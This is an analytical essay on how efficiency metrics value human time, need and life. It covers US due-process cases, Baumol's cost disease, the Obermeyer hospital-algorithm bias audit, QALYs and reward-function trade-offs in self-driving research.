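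Slowness can also be plainly bad. A driver at 60 miles an hour who takes a second and a half to react travels 132 feet before braking. The delay has no benefit that would be lost if a machine could brake sooner.

Slowness is often only a mismatch between a person and a pace that somebody else has set. The philosopher Susan Wendell argued in *The Rejected Body* (1996) that when the pace of life increases, more people become disabled, because fewer can keep up with what others expect. If a phone menu hangs up after five seconds, a caller who needs ten is too slow for it, but the company could fix this by giving callers more time.

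### The price of a fair hearing

Courts have had to decide how much time a person's case deserves. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972) concerned Peter Stanley, who had lived on and off for 18 years with Joan Stanley and had three children with her, but never married her. When she died, Illinois made the children wards of the state. The state had to prove neglect before taking children from mothers or married fathers, but its definition of a parent excluded unmarried fathers, so it could take Stanley's children without considering whether he was a good father.

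The Court ruled that he was entitled to a hearing on his fitness first. The majority accepted that a state may properly want quick procedures, but held that the Constitution recognises "higher values than speed and efficiency". It added that the Bill of Rights protects vulnerable citizens from excessive concern for efficiency, which good officials may have as much as mediocre ones.

Illinois said its aim was the welfare of children, and taking children from a fit father works against that aim. The time a hearing takes is part of what makes the decision good, because a procedure that doesn't assess fitness will sometimes give a different answer, so it isn't a faster way to the same result.

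The same opinion treats another kind of delay as a harm. When the state suggested that Stanley might get the children back later, the Court replied that in the meantime he would be without them and they would suffer from the uncertainty.

*Stanley* is weaker evidence for ranking fairness above cost than its famous phrase suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court expected the extra hearings to cost very little, because fathers who didn't care would not turn up. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained in dissent that nobody had made the argument about administrative inconvenience that the majority answered.

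Four years later the cost was substantial. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man who had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials reviewed a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could object in writing before the payments stopped, but he could get a hearing only afterwards. The Court set out three things to weigh in such cases:

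- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, and how much a further safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court decided that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his disability payments stopped. Disability decisions rest mostly on medical reports, which the majority thought doctors could present well enough on paper. The Court also held that expense alone should not settle such questions but has to count, because the cost of protecting people who probably don't qualify "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

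To see what this weighing involves, suppose an agency stops payments to 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. Earlier hearings would cut the mistakes to 60 and cost 1,000 dollars per person, including benefits paid to people who turn out not to qualify. That is a million dollars to prevent 40 mistakes, or 25,000 dollars each. The agency has to decide whether sparing a disabled person a long period without benefits is worth 25,000 dollars, and whether the money would do more good for other claimants. The Court did not do this calculation, and the two sides in the case could not agree on how often the agency made mistakes. Officials had reversed 58.6 percent or 3.3 percent of decisions, depending on which cases went into the total.

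Counting the cost of a hearing was reasonable and implied nothing bad about Eldridge. The value the U.S. Supreme Court put on what he stood to lose was more doubtful. The majority acknowledged that more than a year could pass between the last payment and a decision after a hearing, but supposed that disabled workers would usually have other resources or could get other public help. Justice William Brennan answered in dissent that Eldridge's home had already been foreclosed on, the family's furniture was gone, and they all slept in one bed. The long wait did Eldridge no good, while an hour or so in front of a judge might have, so an agency that wants to be efficient could start by shortening the wait.

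### Why human work becomes expensive

Suppose wages are 20 dollars an hour. A factory worker takes an hour to make a widget, and a carer takes an hour to visit a housebound client, so a widget and a visit each cost 20 dollars in labour. Then better machines let the factory worker make two widgets an hour, and the factory raises wages to 40 dollars. The care agency has to pay 40 dollars too, or its carers will leave for the factory.

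| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20 | $40 |
| Labour cost of a widget | $20 | $20 |
| Labour cost of a visit | $20 | $40 |

The visit costs twice as much, although the carer does exactly what she did before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* recounts that he published a model of it in 1967, in which one sector becomes more productive and the other doesn't. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* explains the best-known example, a string quartet. A Beethoven quartet needs as many players and as much time as it ever did, but the players' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere.

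In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Helland and Tabarrok apply the Baumol effect to health care and education. Inside the Arts' *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease* quotes Tabarrok's figures for one Beethoven quartet, which takes a total of 2.66 hours of labour. That labour was worth $3.02 at the average wage in 1826 and $70.33 at the average wage in 2010, about 23 times as much.

Helland and Tabarrok call the cost disease a blessing, and the widget example shows why. A household that works 40 hours a week at first earns 800 dollars, just enough to buy 20 widgets and 20 visits. After the change it earns 1,600 dollars and the same purchases cost 1,200, which leaves it 400 dollars. Yet visits now take two thirds of its spending on these purchases, up from half, and anyone who looked only at that share would think care was becoming too expensive. Baumol came to a similar conclusion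 in a 2012 book, according to the Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*.

It is hard to see the expense of care as a fault in carers. A visit costs 40 dollars because a carer could make two widgets in the same hour. The economist Cochrane (2019) goes further and objects to the usual claim that musicians' pay has risen while their productivity hasn't, because the music they play is worth more than before, even though they play no more of it per hour.

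The argument has limits. A pensioner with a fixed 200 dollars a week for care could once buy ten visits and can now buy five. Society as a whole can afford her visits more easily than before, but she can't, because none of the extra income went to her. The mechanism also depends on wages rising with productivity. If the factory instead replaces its workers with machines, some of those workers may look for jobs as carers and push carers' wages down. Not every rise in the cost of care comes from progress elsewhere. Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* accepts the facts that Helland and Tabarrok report but argues that government makes the effect much larger, because public spending raises demand for teachers and medical staff.

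Some services can avoid the cost disease only by turning into a different service. VoxEU's *How William Baumol created cultural economics* observes that having one pianist play a string quartet would save three musicians, and not playing it at all would save all four. Similarly, cutting a care visit from an hour to fifteen minutes reduces the cost per visit by three quarters but changes the kind of visit it is.

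Mayer argues in *Devaluing the Human* that capitalism measures workers' worth by their wages, and that computers therefore come out as more "valuable" than people, since they produce more and need no sleep, health care or salary. This argument uses the wage both as a measure of worth, so that a high wage counts in the worker's favour, and as a cost to the employer, so that it counts against the worker. People do switch from the first use to the second when they say that a machine is worth more because it is cheap, but the arithmetic doesn't require them to.

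Buyers may also still want a person to do the work. Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* distinguishes tasks where customers may simply prefer a human from tasks that may need a human's moral judgment. If AI makes most other things cheaper, human attention may become a luxury. Comment's *Seeing AI, Seeing Ourselves* warns that human teachers and carers could increasingly be reserved for people who can pay extra. That would be a failure of distribution, much like the one in the pensioner's case.

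### Fragility and dependence

In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum examines what the Greeks thought about luck and the good life. In her reading, Plato looked for a good life that no accident could spoil, built on goods such as contemplation. The tragedians and Aristotle thought that a good life also needs friendship, love and a share in politics. These depend on other people, so a person can lose them without having done anything wrong, and the only sure way to avoid losing them is to go without them.

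This is a strong argument about grief, but it doesn't extend to every weakness. Friendship makes grief possible, but it doesn't depend on our being vulnerable to diseases like tuberculosis. Nussbaum also doesn't suggest that suffering generally improves people. Her book ends with Euripides' Hecuba, a queen whose good character collapses after a trusted friend murders her son.

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), starts from the fact that everyone depends on others in infancy and most people do again in illness or old age. He complains that moral philosophers have usually written as if they and their readers were healthy adults and the sick were somebody else. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Feder Kittay draws on life with her daughter, who has severe cognitive disabilities, to argue that theories of justice that imagine citizens as independent equals overlook both people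 who need care and their carers, who come to depend on others for support. Many of these carers are relatives, and productivity figures leave out their unpaid work.

Disability scholars object to parts of both the efficiency view and its alternatives. Many hold that stairs, timetables and other people's attitudes cause much of the disadvantage that others blame on disabled bodies. Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), defends the view that a physical disability is a difference that doesn't by itself make someone worse off. Tom Shakespeare, a sociologist who is himself disabled, argued in *Disability Rights and Wrongs* (2006) that impairments can bring pain and limits that no change in society would remove. People who praise dependence should also take seriously how campaigners for independent living define independence, as control over the help one receives. By this definition,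 someone who needs help with washing can be independent if she decides who comes and when, and she may not want her need treated as a chance for others to show compassion.

The most prominent recent defence of human limits is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Pope Leo XIV, May 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, about AI. In paragraph 112, Leo describes a vision of life in which people seek to have more, reduce weakness and control everything. He warns that when efficiency becomes the "ultimate measure of value", people are tempted to treat themselves as projects to optimise. Paragraph 118 comes closest to the strong form of the charge. Leo writes there that people now tend to see incapacity, illness, old age, suffering and vulnerability each primarily as "a defect to be corrected". He thinks people often flourish through their limits, because compassion and concern for others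 arise there.

Paragraph 128 says that an error in an algorithm is only a flaw to correct, while an error can change a person profoundly. Paragraph 158 says that economic models that exalt efficiency often treat it as useless to invest in people who are disadvantaged or who develop more slowly.

In paragraph 118 of the encyclical, Leo XIV accepts that it is right to relieve suffering, and he later welcomes technology that does so. In paragraph 112, he objects to efficiency only when it is made the highest standard, which most people who use a productivity figure do not do. But paragraph 118 gives no rule for deciding which limits to treat and which to accept. It also matters who bears the consequences of a limit. When a trainee doctor gives the wrong dose, the doctor may become wiser, but the patient is the one put at risk. The claim in paragraph 158 is the easiest to test, because an investigator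 could check whether a school or training scheme with efficiency targets turns away people who learn slowly.

### The case for overcoming limits

Human limits kill people when tired nurses misread labels or doctors miss tumours. Hanna, King and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, combined earlier studies of several cancers and found that each four-week delay before surgery was associated with a risk of death about 6 to 8 percent higher. An efficiency metric that leads a hospital to operate a month sooner helps its patients in a way that respecting slowness cannot.

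Delay also tends to hurt the weakest most. Someone with a year's savings can wait a year for a benefits decision, but Eldridge lost his house. Rich patients can often pay to avoid a queue. Critics who defend slow institutions as a protection for the vulnerable should therefore check whether the vulnerable are the ones waiting.

The instinct that our present limits are about right may also reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) discusses this bias and cites a study in which two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among combinations of price and reliability. One group had much more reliable service than the other. About 60 percent of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6 percent chose what the other group had.

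To detect this bias, they propose that anyone who thinks changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse overall should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If that would also be worse, the person has to explain why the present level is better than any level near it. This would be an odd coincidence, since most possible levels are not the best. For example, people who oppose raising human intelligence by safe medical means rarely want to lower it.

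Bostrom and Ord add a second thought experiment. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and causes mild brain damage, so everyone takes a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison disappears. People will now become cleverer than they were at the start unless someone adds more poison to the water, which would be absurd. They conclude that the higher intelligence would have been worth having in the first place.

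The test weakens some defences of fragility. If illness is good because it makes people compassionate, more illness should be better. Hardly anyone believes that, which makes it difficult to explain why the present amount should be right. Other defences pass the test. Someone who objects to cutting a care visit from 60 minutes to 45 may gladly accept 75, and so isn't defending the status quo. The defence of grief also passes the test in a way, since many people would accept more grief if it came from having more people to love, because they want the love.

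Bostrom and Ord describe several ways to meet their test. Evolution may already have found the best level of a trait, the change may cost too much to make, or its risks may outweigh the likely gains. They also don't rule out that some actions are wrong whatever their consequences, so the test doesn't apply to a claim like Stanley's about what the state owed him. Clarke (2016) argues that there is another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe. It is still worth applying when someone praises a limit that other people have to live with.

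### What "superhuman" compares

Machines that lack some human limits now do many tasks better than people. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to calling such machines "superhuman" because the word suggests that they are better than people. Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio uses the word for AI that outperforms people on a vast range of tasks. OpenAI similarly defines artificial general intelligence by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Vallor thinks such definitions reduce human intelligence to what markets will pay for, and so make everything else about people irrelevant.

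Bengio's use of "superhuman" is easy to defend if the word only describes performance, as when we say that a crane has superhuman strength. His warnings that people might lose control of AI depend on what the systems can do, and they would be just as urgent if nobody thought the systems better than us. Vallor agrees that powerful and unreliable systems need much better governance, and objects only to the vocabulary. She is right that doing more tasks, faster, is a poor definition of being more than human. This would remain true even if AI outperformed everyone at every paid job, since a machine that reads bedtime stories with fewer mistakes doesn't make anyone a worse parent.

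### From counting a cost to finding a defect

Critics who hold the strong form of the charge usually argue that because an efficiency metric gives a better score when work takes less human time, whoever uses the metric wants less human time in the work. They add that people want less of what they think is defective, and conclude that the metric's users must think human time is defective.

The last step is wrong because people also try to use less of things they value highly, as hikers in a desert do with water and hospitals do with nurses' time.

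The mathematics of optimization makes this precise. Suppose a clinic wants a plan x that brings its patients the greatest benefit B(x). The plan takes h(x) hours of nursing, and the nurses have only H hours. Under standard conditions the clinic can find the best plan with the help of the expression

B(x) − λ(h(x) − H)

where λ is the additional benefit that one more hour of nursing would bring. Each hour that a plan uses counts against it at the rate λ. If an extra hour would prevent two falls, then using an hour costs two falls. If the nurses could do everything useful and still have time left, λ would be zero and their time would cost nothing. In this calculation a high charge on nurses' time means that nurses can do a lot of good with it. (A penalty on an AI system for asking a person a question can have the same meaning.)

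A defect is different, because people would rather not have it even for free. Suppose the clinic's manager is offered a free extra hour of nursing. A manager who sees nurses' time as scarce will take it. One who has to provide a fixed number of appointments as cheaply as possible may have no use for it, which shows indifference to what the nurse could have done. Only a manager who would refuse the hour because it involves a nurse comes close to treating nurses as defects.

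The metric looks the same in all these cases, so we need to know more about how people use it. Suppose a carer earns 40 dollars an hour and visits eight clients in an eight-hour day. She spends 40 minutes with each client and 20 minutes writing notes on each visit. The agency then buys software that writes the notes at negligible cost. The agency could use the saved time in four ways.

| Use of the saved time | Clients seen | Minutes with each | Carer's daily pay | Cost per visit |
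|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the software) | 8 | 40 | $320 | $40.00 |
| Longer visits | 8 | 60 | $320 | $40.00 |
| More clients | 12 | 40 | $320 | $26.67 |
| Shorter day, same pay | 8 | 40 | $320 | $40.00 |
| Shorter day, less pay | 8 | 40 | $213 | $26.67 |

Cost per visit falls by a third whether the agency sees four more people from its waiting list or cuts the carer's pay by a third. It doesn't fall if clients get longer visits or the carer gets to go home early. This is a small example of the middle form of the charge. The carer's pay and the client's time with her are the main reasons the agency matters to either of them, but the metric counts the pay only as a cost and leaves out the client's time.

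Whether slowness is a defect depends partly on whose time it takes. A caller who spends less time on hold gets that time back, so counting hold time as a loss treats her time as valuable. A care visit is harder to judge, because an agency that shortens it saves money while the carer loses pay and the client loses company.

It also matters who gets what is saved. Clients on the waiting list have a good claim to some of it, which is why the third row of the table is not obviously worse than the second. In paragraph 156 of the encyclical, Leo XIV suggests that employers who introduce automation should also take verifiable measures to protect workers' jobs, retraining and participation. With such measures, he writes, technology can free human time instead of excluding people. In the last row of the table, the software frees two hours and forty minutes of the carer's day, but she loses a third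 of her income.

Finally, it matters whether the people affected could refuse. A client who picks a short, cheap visit over a long one has made her own judgment about her time, but we learn very little from her agreement if the only alternative is no visit. Stanley and Eldridge had no say in which procedure the state used. Refusal is an imperfect guide, since people who have given up expecting help may accept almost anything, but an agency that lets clients keep the longer visit at least finds out how many want it.

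Suppose an agency halves its visits, keeps the savings and leaves its clients with nowhere else to go. The clients would have good reason to think the agency doesn't care about them. But to show that it regards their slowness as a defect, a critic would need more evidence, such as managers avoiding slow clients even when the state pays in full for the extra time.

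## What happens when cost or earnings stand in for need or worth?

When an organisation's staff want to rank people by need or importance but can't measure either directly, they may use a sum of money instead. This can put some people last even if no one there thinks less of them. The best-known case in AI is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

### A health algorithm that predicted spending

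Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

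The developers trained the algorithm on insurance claims. It used a year of each patient's records, including age, sex, diagnoses and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. In machine learning, the quantity an algorithm is trained to predict is called the label. Patients who scored in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically. The software referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

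Spending is only a partial proxy for illness. Sicker people usually need more care, but spending also depends on whether they get it. Suppose treatment costs 1,250 dollars a year per illness in one group and 1,000 dollars in another that has more trouble seeing a doctor. A patient with four illnesses in the first group and a patient with five in the second would each cost 5,000 dollars a year. A model that predicted spending perfectly would give them the same score.

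Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, which outside researchers rarely get, and could link them to medical records. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They checked whether Black and White patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

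Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal spending, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

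The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite other research on transport, childcare, discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them, but their own data do not show how much each contributed.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, a simulation replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

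They also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data but with different labels. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
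| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the larger rise, to 46.5 percent, to a change of label, but that figure comes from the simulation, which used patients' race and actual health. The new algorithms had to predict health without data on race.

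Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 percent if it had chosen the patients predicted to have the most illnesses.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Using a new label that combined health with spending, while keeping the same inputs and training method, cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

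### Measurement error and value choice

Measurement error occurs when a proxy measures its target inaccurately. People who agree on the target can agree that a more accurate proxy would be better. Choosing the target is a value choice, and people may disagree about it even when the proxy measures the target exactly. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the complaint would remain if the data were perfect.

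The hospital algorithm is mostly a case of measurement error. The programme was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, and the algorithm passed over many of them. But the programme was partly meant to save money. For a manager who only wanted to find expensive patients, the original label would have been the best of the three, so choosing among the labels also means deciding what the programme is for.

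In this case, high spending counted in a patient's favour because it led to extra care. The patients who lost out were those the health system had already spent too little on. The case therefore doesn't support the strong form of the charge, that efficiency metrics treat human expense as a defect.

Later research treats the case as an example of a general problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which discusses data bias under the EU's AI Act, calls measurement bias inevitable, and especially worrying when it biases labels against a vulnerable group. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that developers often design such tools to predict spending. But checking a label for bias may not take much data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, researchers used the records of 1,024 patients, 3 percent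 of those available, to determine which of the three labels in the table would be least biased.

A similar error can occur even if no developer chooses the proxy. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested a language model that rated how urgently emergency patients needed care. The model gave higher ratings to patients who had come by ambulance. White patients were more likely to come by ambulance than equally ill Black patients, so the model could rate them as more urgent for no medical reason.

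The hospital algorithm broke no regulator's rule, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In 2024 the US health department told providers that receive federal money not to discriminate through such tools, and to look for tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. The algorithm did not use race, so looking for race would not have revealed the problem.

### Lives valued by earnings

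An old way to put a money value on a life is to add up what the person would have earned. Economists call this the human capital method. They discount later earnings at a rate r, because a dollar today can earn interest:

value = sum over future years t of (earnings in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a rate of 3 percent, and with retirement at 65, the method gives these values:

| Person | Value of life |
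|---|---|
| Aged 30, earns $60,000 a year | $1,289,000 |
| Aged 30, earns $15,000 a year | $322,000 |
| Aged 60, earns $60,000 a year | $275,000 |
| Retired, or too disabled to work | $0 |

When people are valued by their earnings, a worker on piece rates who makes half as many parts as a colleague counts for half as much. One version of this method also subtracts what people consume. A pensioner who would have spent 20,000 dollars a year for another ten years then has a value of about minus 171,000 dollars after discounting, so her death would count as a gain.

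After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a fund for the victims' families and required its administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, to consider lost earnings. Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to about $7 million. Feinberg later argued that any similar fund should pay every family the same amount.

Valuing a life by earnings is reasonable if a court only wants to replace the income a family has lost. Using the same method to decide whose death is worth preventing is a value choice, and perfect salary records would not make it more acceptable. Earnings can also be an inaccurate measure because they leave out unpaid work such as nursing a relative.

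Governments can avoid the effect by using one value for every life, as US agencies generally do for rich and poor people. They base this value on people's average willingness to pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Whether the value should vary with age has been harder to settle. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried a value about 37 percent lower for people over 70, but abandoned it after protests.

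### Time valued by wages

If a plumber sits in traffic during working hours, the employer loses roughly an hour's pay for each hour of delay, so the wage is a good measure of the loss. Analysts have also used wages to value commuting and waiting. They reason that people who could earn 20 dollars by working another hour must value an hour of their own time at about 20 dollars. But many people can't choose their hours, and retired people have no wage.

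Suppose a city can afford to shorten trips by ten minutes on a bus route or on a commuter road.

| | Travellers | Hours saved | Average wage | Value at own wages | Value at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus route | 600 | 100 | $15 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Commuter road | 300 | 50 | $40 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If the city values time by each traveller's wage, it will improve the road, even though improving the bus route would save twice as many hours. If a third of the bus passengers are retired and the city values their time at zero, the bus route's benefit falls to 1,000 dollars. A retired woman who walks slowly might save more time than anyone else from a bus stop nearer her home, but the time she saved would add nothing to the total.

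The best argument for using wages to value time is that better-paid people will usually pay more to save it. That is a good reason for a company to build a toll road where drivers earn a lot. When taxpayers fund the road, however, the city is making a value judgment that ten minutes of a well-paid person's time matters more, even if the wage figures are accurate. The US Department of Transportation avoids most of the effect on local trips by using a national median income for everyone, though it has set higher values for air passengers, who tend to earn more.

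### Years of life weighted by health

Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), a report by the National Council on Disability, a US federal advisory agency, explains how they work. Analysts give each state of health a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect health, and multiply that weight by the years a person spends in that state. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Earnings do not enter the calculation, so a poor person's year counts as much as a rich person's.

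Suppose a drug costs 600,000 dollars and gives patients ten more years. For a patient in otherwise perfect health, it costs 60,000 dollars per QALY. For a wheelchair user with a weight of 0.7, it costs about 86,000. An insurer with a limit of 75,000 dollars would find the drug worth buying for the first patient but not for the second. In practice, insurers usually decide about whole groups of patients, so the people most at risk of being denied a drug are those who would live longer with it but still have their condition. Age matters too, since a cure that gives a 30-year-old fifty more years may give a 75-year-old only ten.

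QALY weights come from questionnaires and surveys. The most common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its oldest version offers three answers about mobility: no problems in walking about, some problems, or confined to bed. The National Council on Disability objects that these answers overlook people who can't walk but get around in a wheelchair. Researchers then survey people about how strongly they prefer one state of health to another. According to *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, most QALYs rely on the answers of the general public, and there is no evidence that nondisabled people can accurately report what disabled people experience.

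If wheelchair users live as well as other people, a survey weight of 0.7 for their quality of life is a measurement error. Asking wheelchair users might raise the weight to 0.95. Extending their lives would then count for almost as much as extending anyone else's, but restoring their ability to walk would be worth only 0.05 QALYs a year instead of 0.3. Some of these answers may come from people who have stopped expecting much, as Sen warned, but it would be condescending to assume this of every disabled person who is content.

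Better surveys cannot settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about a value choice. Someone in constant pain may agree that a year with pain is worse than a year without it, and still deny that saving her life matters less than saving someone else's.

The effect reverses when a treatment improves health. Raising a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years produces 2 QALYs, while a person in perfect health has nothing to gain. Ma, Neumann and colleagues examined 11 published analyses of treatments for chronic diseases such as arthritis and diabetes in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?* In nine of the analyses, disabled patients gained more QALYs or treatment was more cost-effective for them. They conclude that QALYs do not inherently disadvantage disabled people. This is good evidence against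 a blanket claim of discrimination, but it doesn't answer the objection about treatments that lengthen life without removing a disability.

### Legal limits in the United States

Congress accepted part of the disability objection in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. In a letter to regulators, the asthma and allergy charity AAFA (2023) quotes the law's ban on the government using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide what Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, will cover or pay. The ban also applies to recommendations from a research institute that Congress set up to compare treatments. A later law on drug prices, quoted in a letter signed by the kidney patients' association AAKP, bars officials who negotiate prices from using research in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable.

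The US Department of Health and Human Services set a broader rule for organisations it funds in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), these organisations may not deny or limit care using a tool that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". This wording does not rule out using QALYs to compare treatments that only improve quality of life. In August 2026 the federal government and three states proposed to settle a lawsuit by removing the wider regulation's provisions on community living. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) condemns the proposal but says the regulation's other parts would stay in place.

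Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024) reports that the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for a wider ban on QALYs, which the Biden administration opposed. The proposal returned in June 2025 as the U.S. Congress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025). Meanwhile, QALYs could affect Medicare indirectly. Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) points out that a proposed US policy would use foreign drug prices as benchmarks, and other countries use QALYs when they set those prices.

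### Rationing without a measure, and proposed repairs

Health economists reply that an insurer with a limited budget has to ration care whether or not it counts QALYs. With 6 million dollars, it can buy the 600,000-dollar drug for ten people, who gain 100 years of life between them, or pay for a vaccine that gives other people 1,000 years. If it buys the drug, it turns down the people who needed the vaccine, some of whom may also be disabled. An insurer with no common measure can make this choice without explaining it or even noticing. The National Council on Disability itself found little transparency in how insurers make these decisions.

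The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that uses QALYs to assess drugs, also accused the council of assuming that any price a monopoly drugmaker sets is fair. If a drug fails the insurer's test at $600,000, the company can lower the price. These are strong arguments for measuring benefits, but they don't show that extra years should count for less when a disabled person lives them.

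Several proposed measures avoid that result. Equal value of life years gained, which ICER reports alongside QALYs, counts each added year at the general population's average quality of life, regardless of who gains it. Health years in total counts added years and improvements in quality separately, then adds them together. In the table, each drug adds ten years of life, and for simplicity the average quality is 1.

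| Quality of the added years | QALYs | Equal value of life years gained | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Raised by the drug from 0.7 to 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

Equal value of life years gained removes the penalty in the second row, but it does not count the better health in the third. PIPC, a patient advocacy group, points out this weakness and says that every measure favours some conditions over others. Health years in total counts the improvement, but an insurer using it has to accept that a year of added life is worth the same as a full point of quality for a year. Generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness gives more weight to improvements for people who start in worse health.

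The National Council on Disability prefers multi-criteria decision analysis, in which an insurer scores each benefit of a treatment separately and then chooses its weight. The council admits that no single alternative does everything QALYs do, and that many alternatives can also discriminate if people use them carelessly. An insurer that gives a low weight to survival with a disability could still reach the same result as QALYs, but if it published the weights, patients could challenge that specific number.

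## How do reward functions put a price on human time and safety?

When developers write a reward function with more than one term, they have to decide how much each term counts. The points they assign determine how much of one thing the system should give up to get more of another. An insurer makes the same kind of decision when it scores several benefits of a drug.

Suppose a self-driving car earns one point for each kilometre it travels towards its destination and loses 100 points for each crash. Staying parked scores zero. If the car crashes every 50 km, it loses a net 50 points over that distance, so it would score higher by staying parked. If it crashes every 200 km, it gains a net 100 points over that distance, so it would score higher by driving. Driving and parking score the same at one crash per 100 km. This is the indifference point, the rate of exchange at which an objective ranks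 two outcomes equally. Here, the reward function gives one crash the same weight as 100 km of progress.

Multiplying every number by ten would leave that trade-off unchanged, since only the ratios matter. Adding a term creates new trade-offs. If the car also loses one point for each minute of a trip, each minute cancels the point earned for a kilometre, and a crash is penalised as much as 100 extra minutes of travel. The developer may have added the time penalty only to stop the car from dawdling.

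### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated indifference points for other researchers' published reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its training problem, so they wrote to the researchers behind the others for the missing details.

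For nine of the ten, they could compare three trips. In one the car stays parked, in another it drives well but crashes halfway, and in the last it arrives safely. If G is the total reward for a trip, the indifference point is the share p of safe trips at which

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

One paper on crossing road junctions used a reward function in which the car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points if it crashes, and gains 1 point for getting across. The car therefore loses 1 point if it stays put until the 20-second limit, scores 0.8 if it crosses safely in four seconds, and loses 10.1 if it crashes halfway. With these scores, trying to cross is better on average than staying put if the chance of crossing safely is above 83.5%, or about five safe crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores better than staying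 put as long as the car averages more than 110 metres between crashes.

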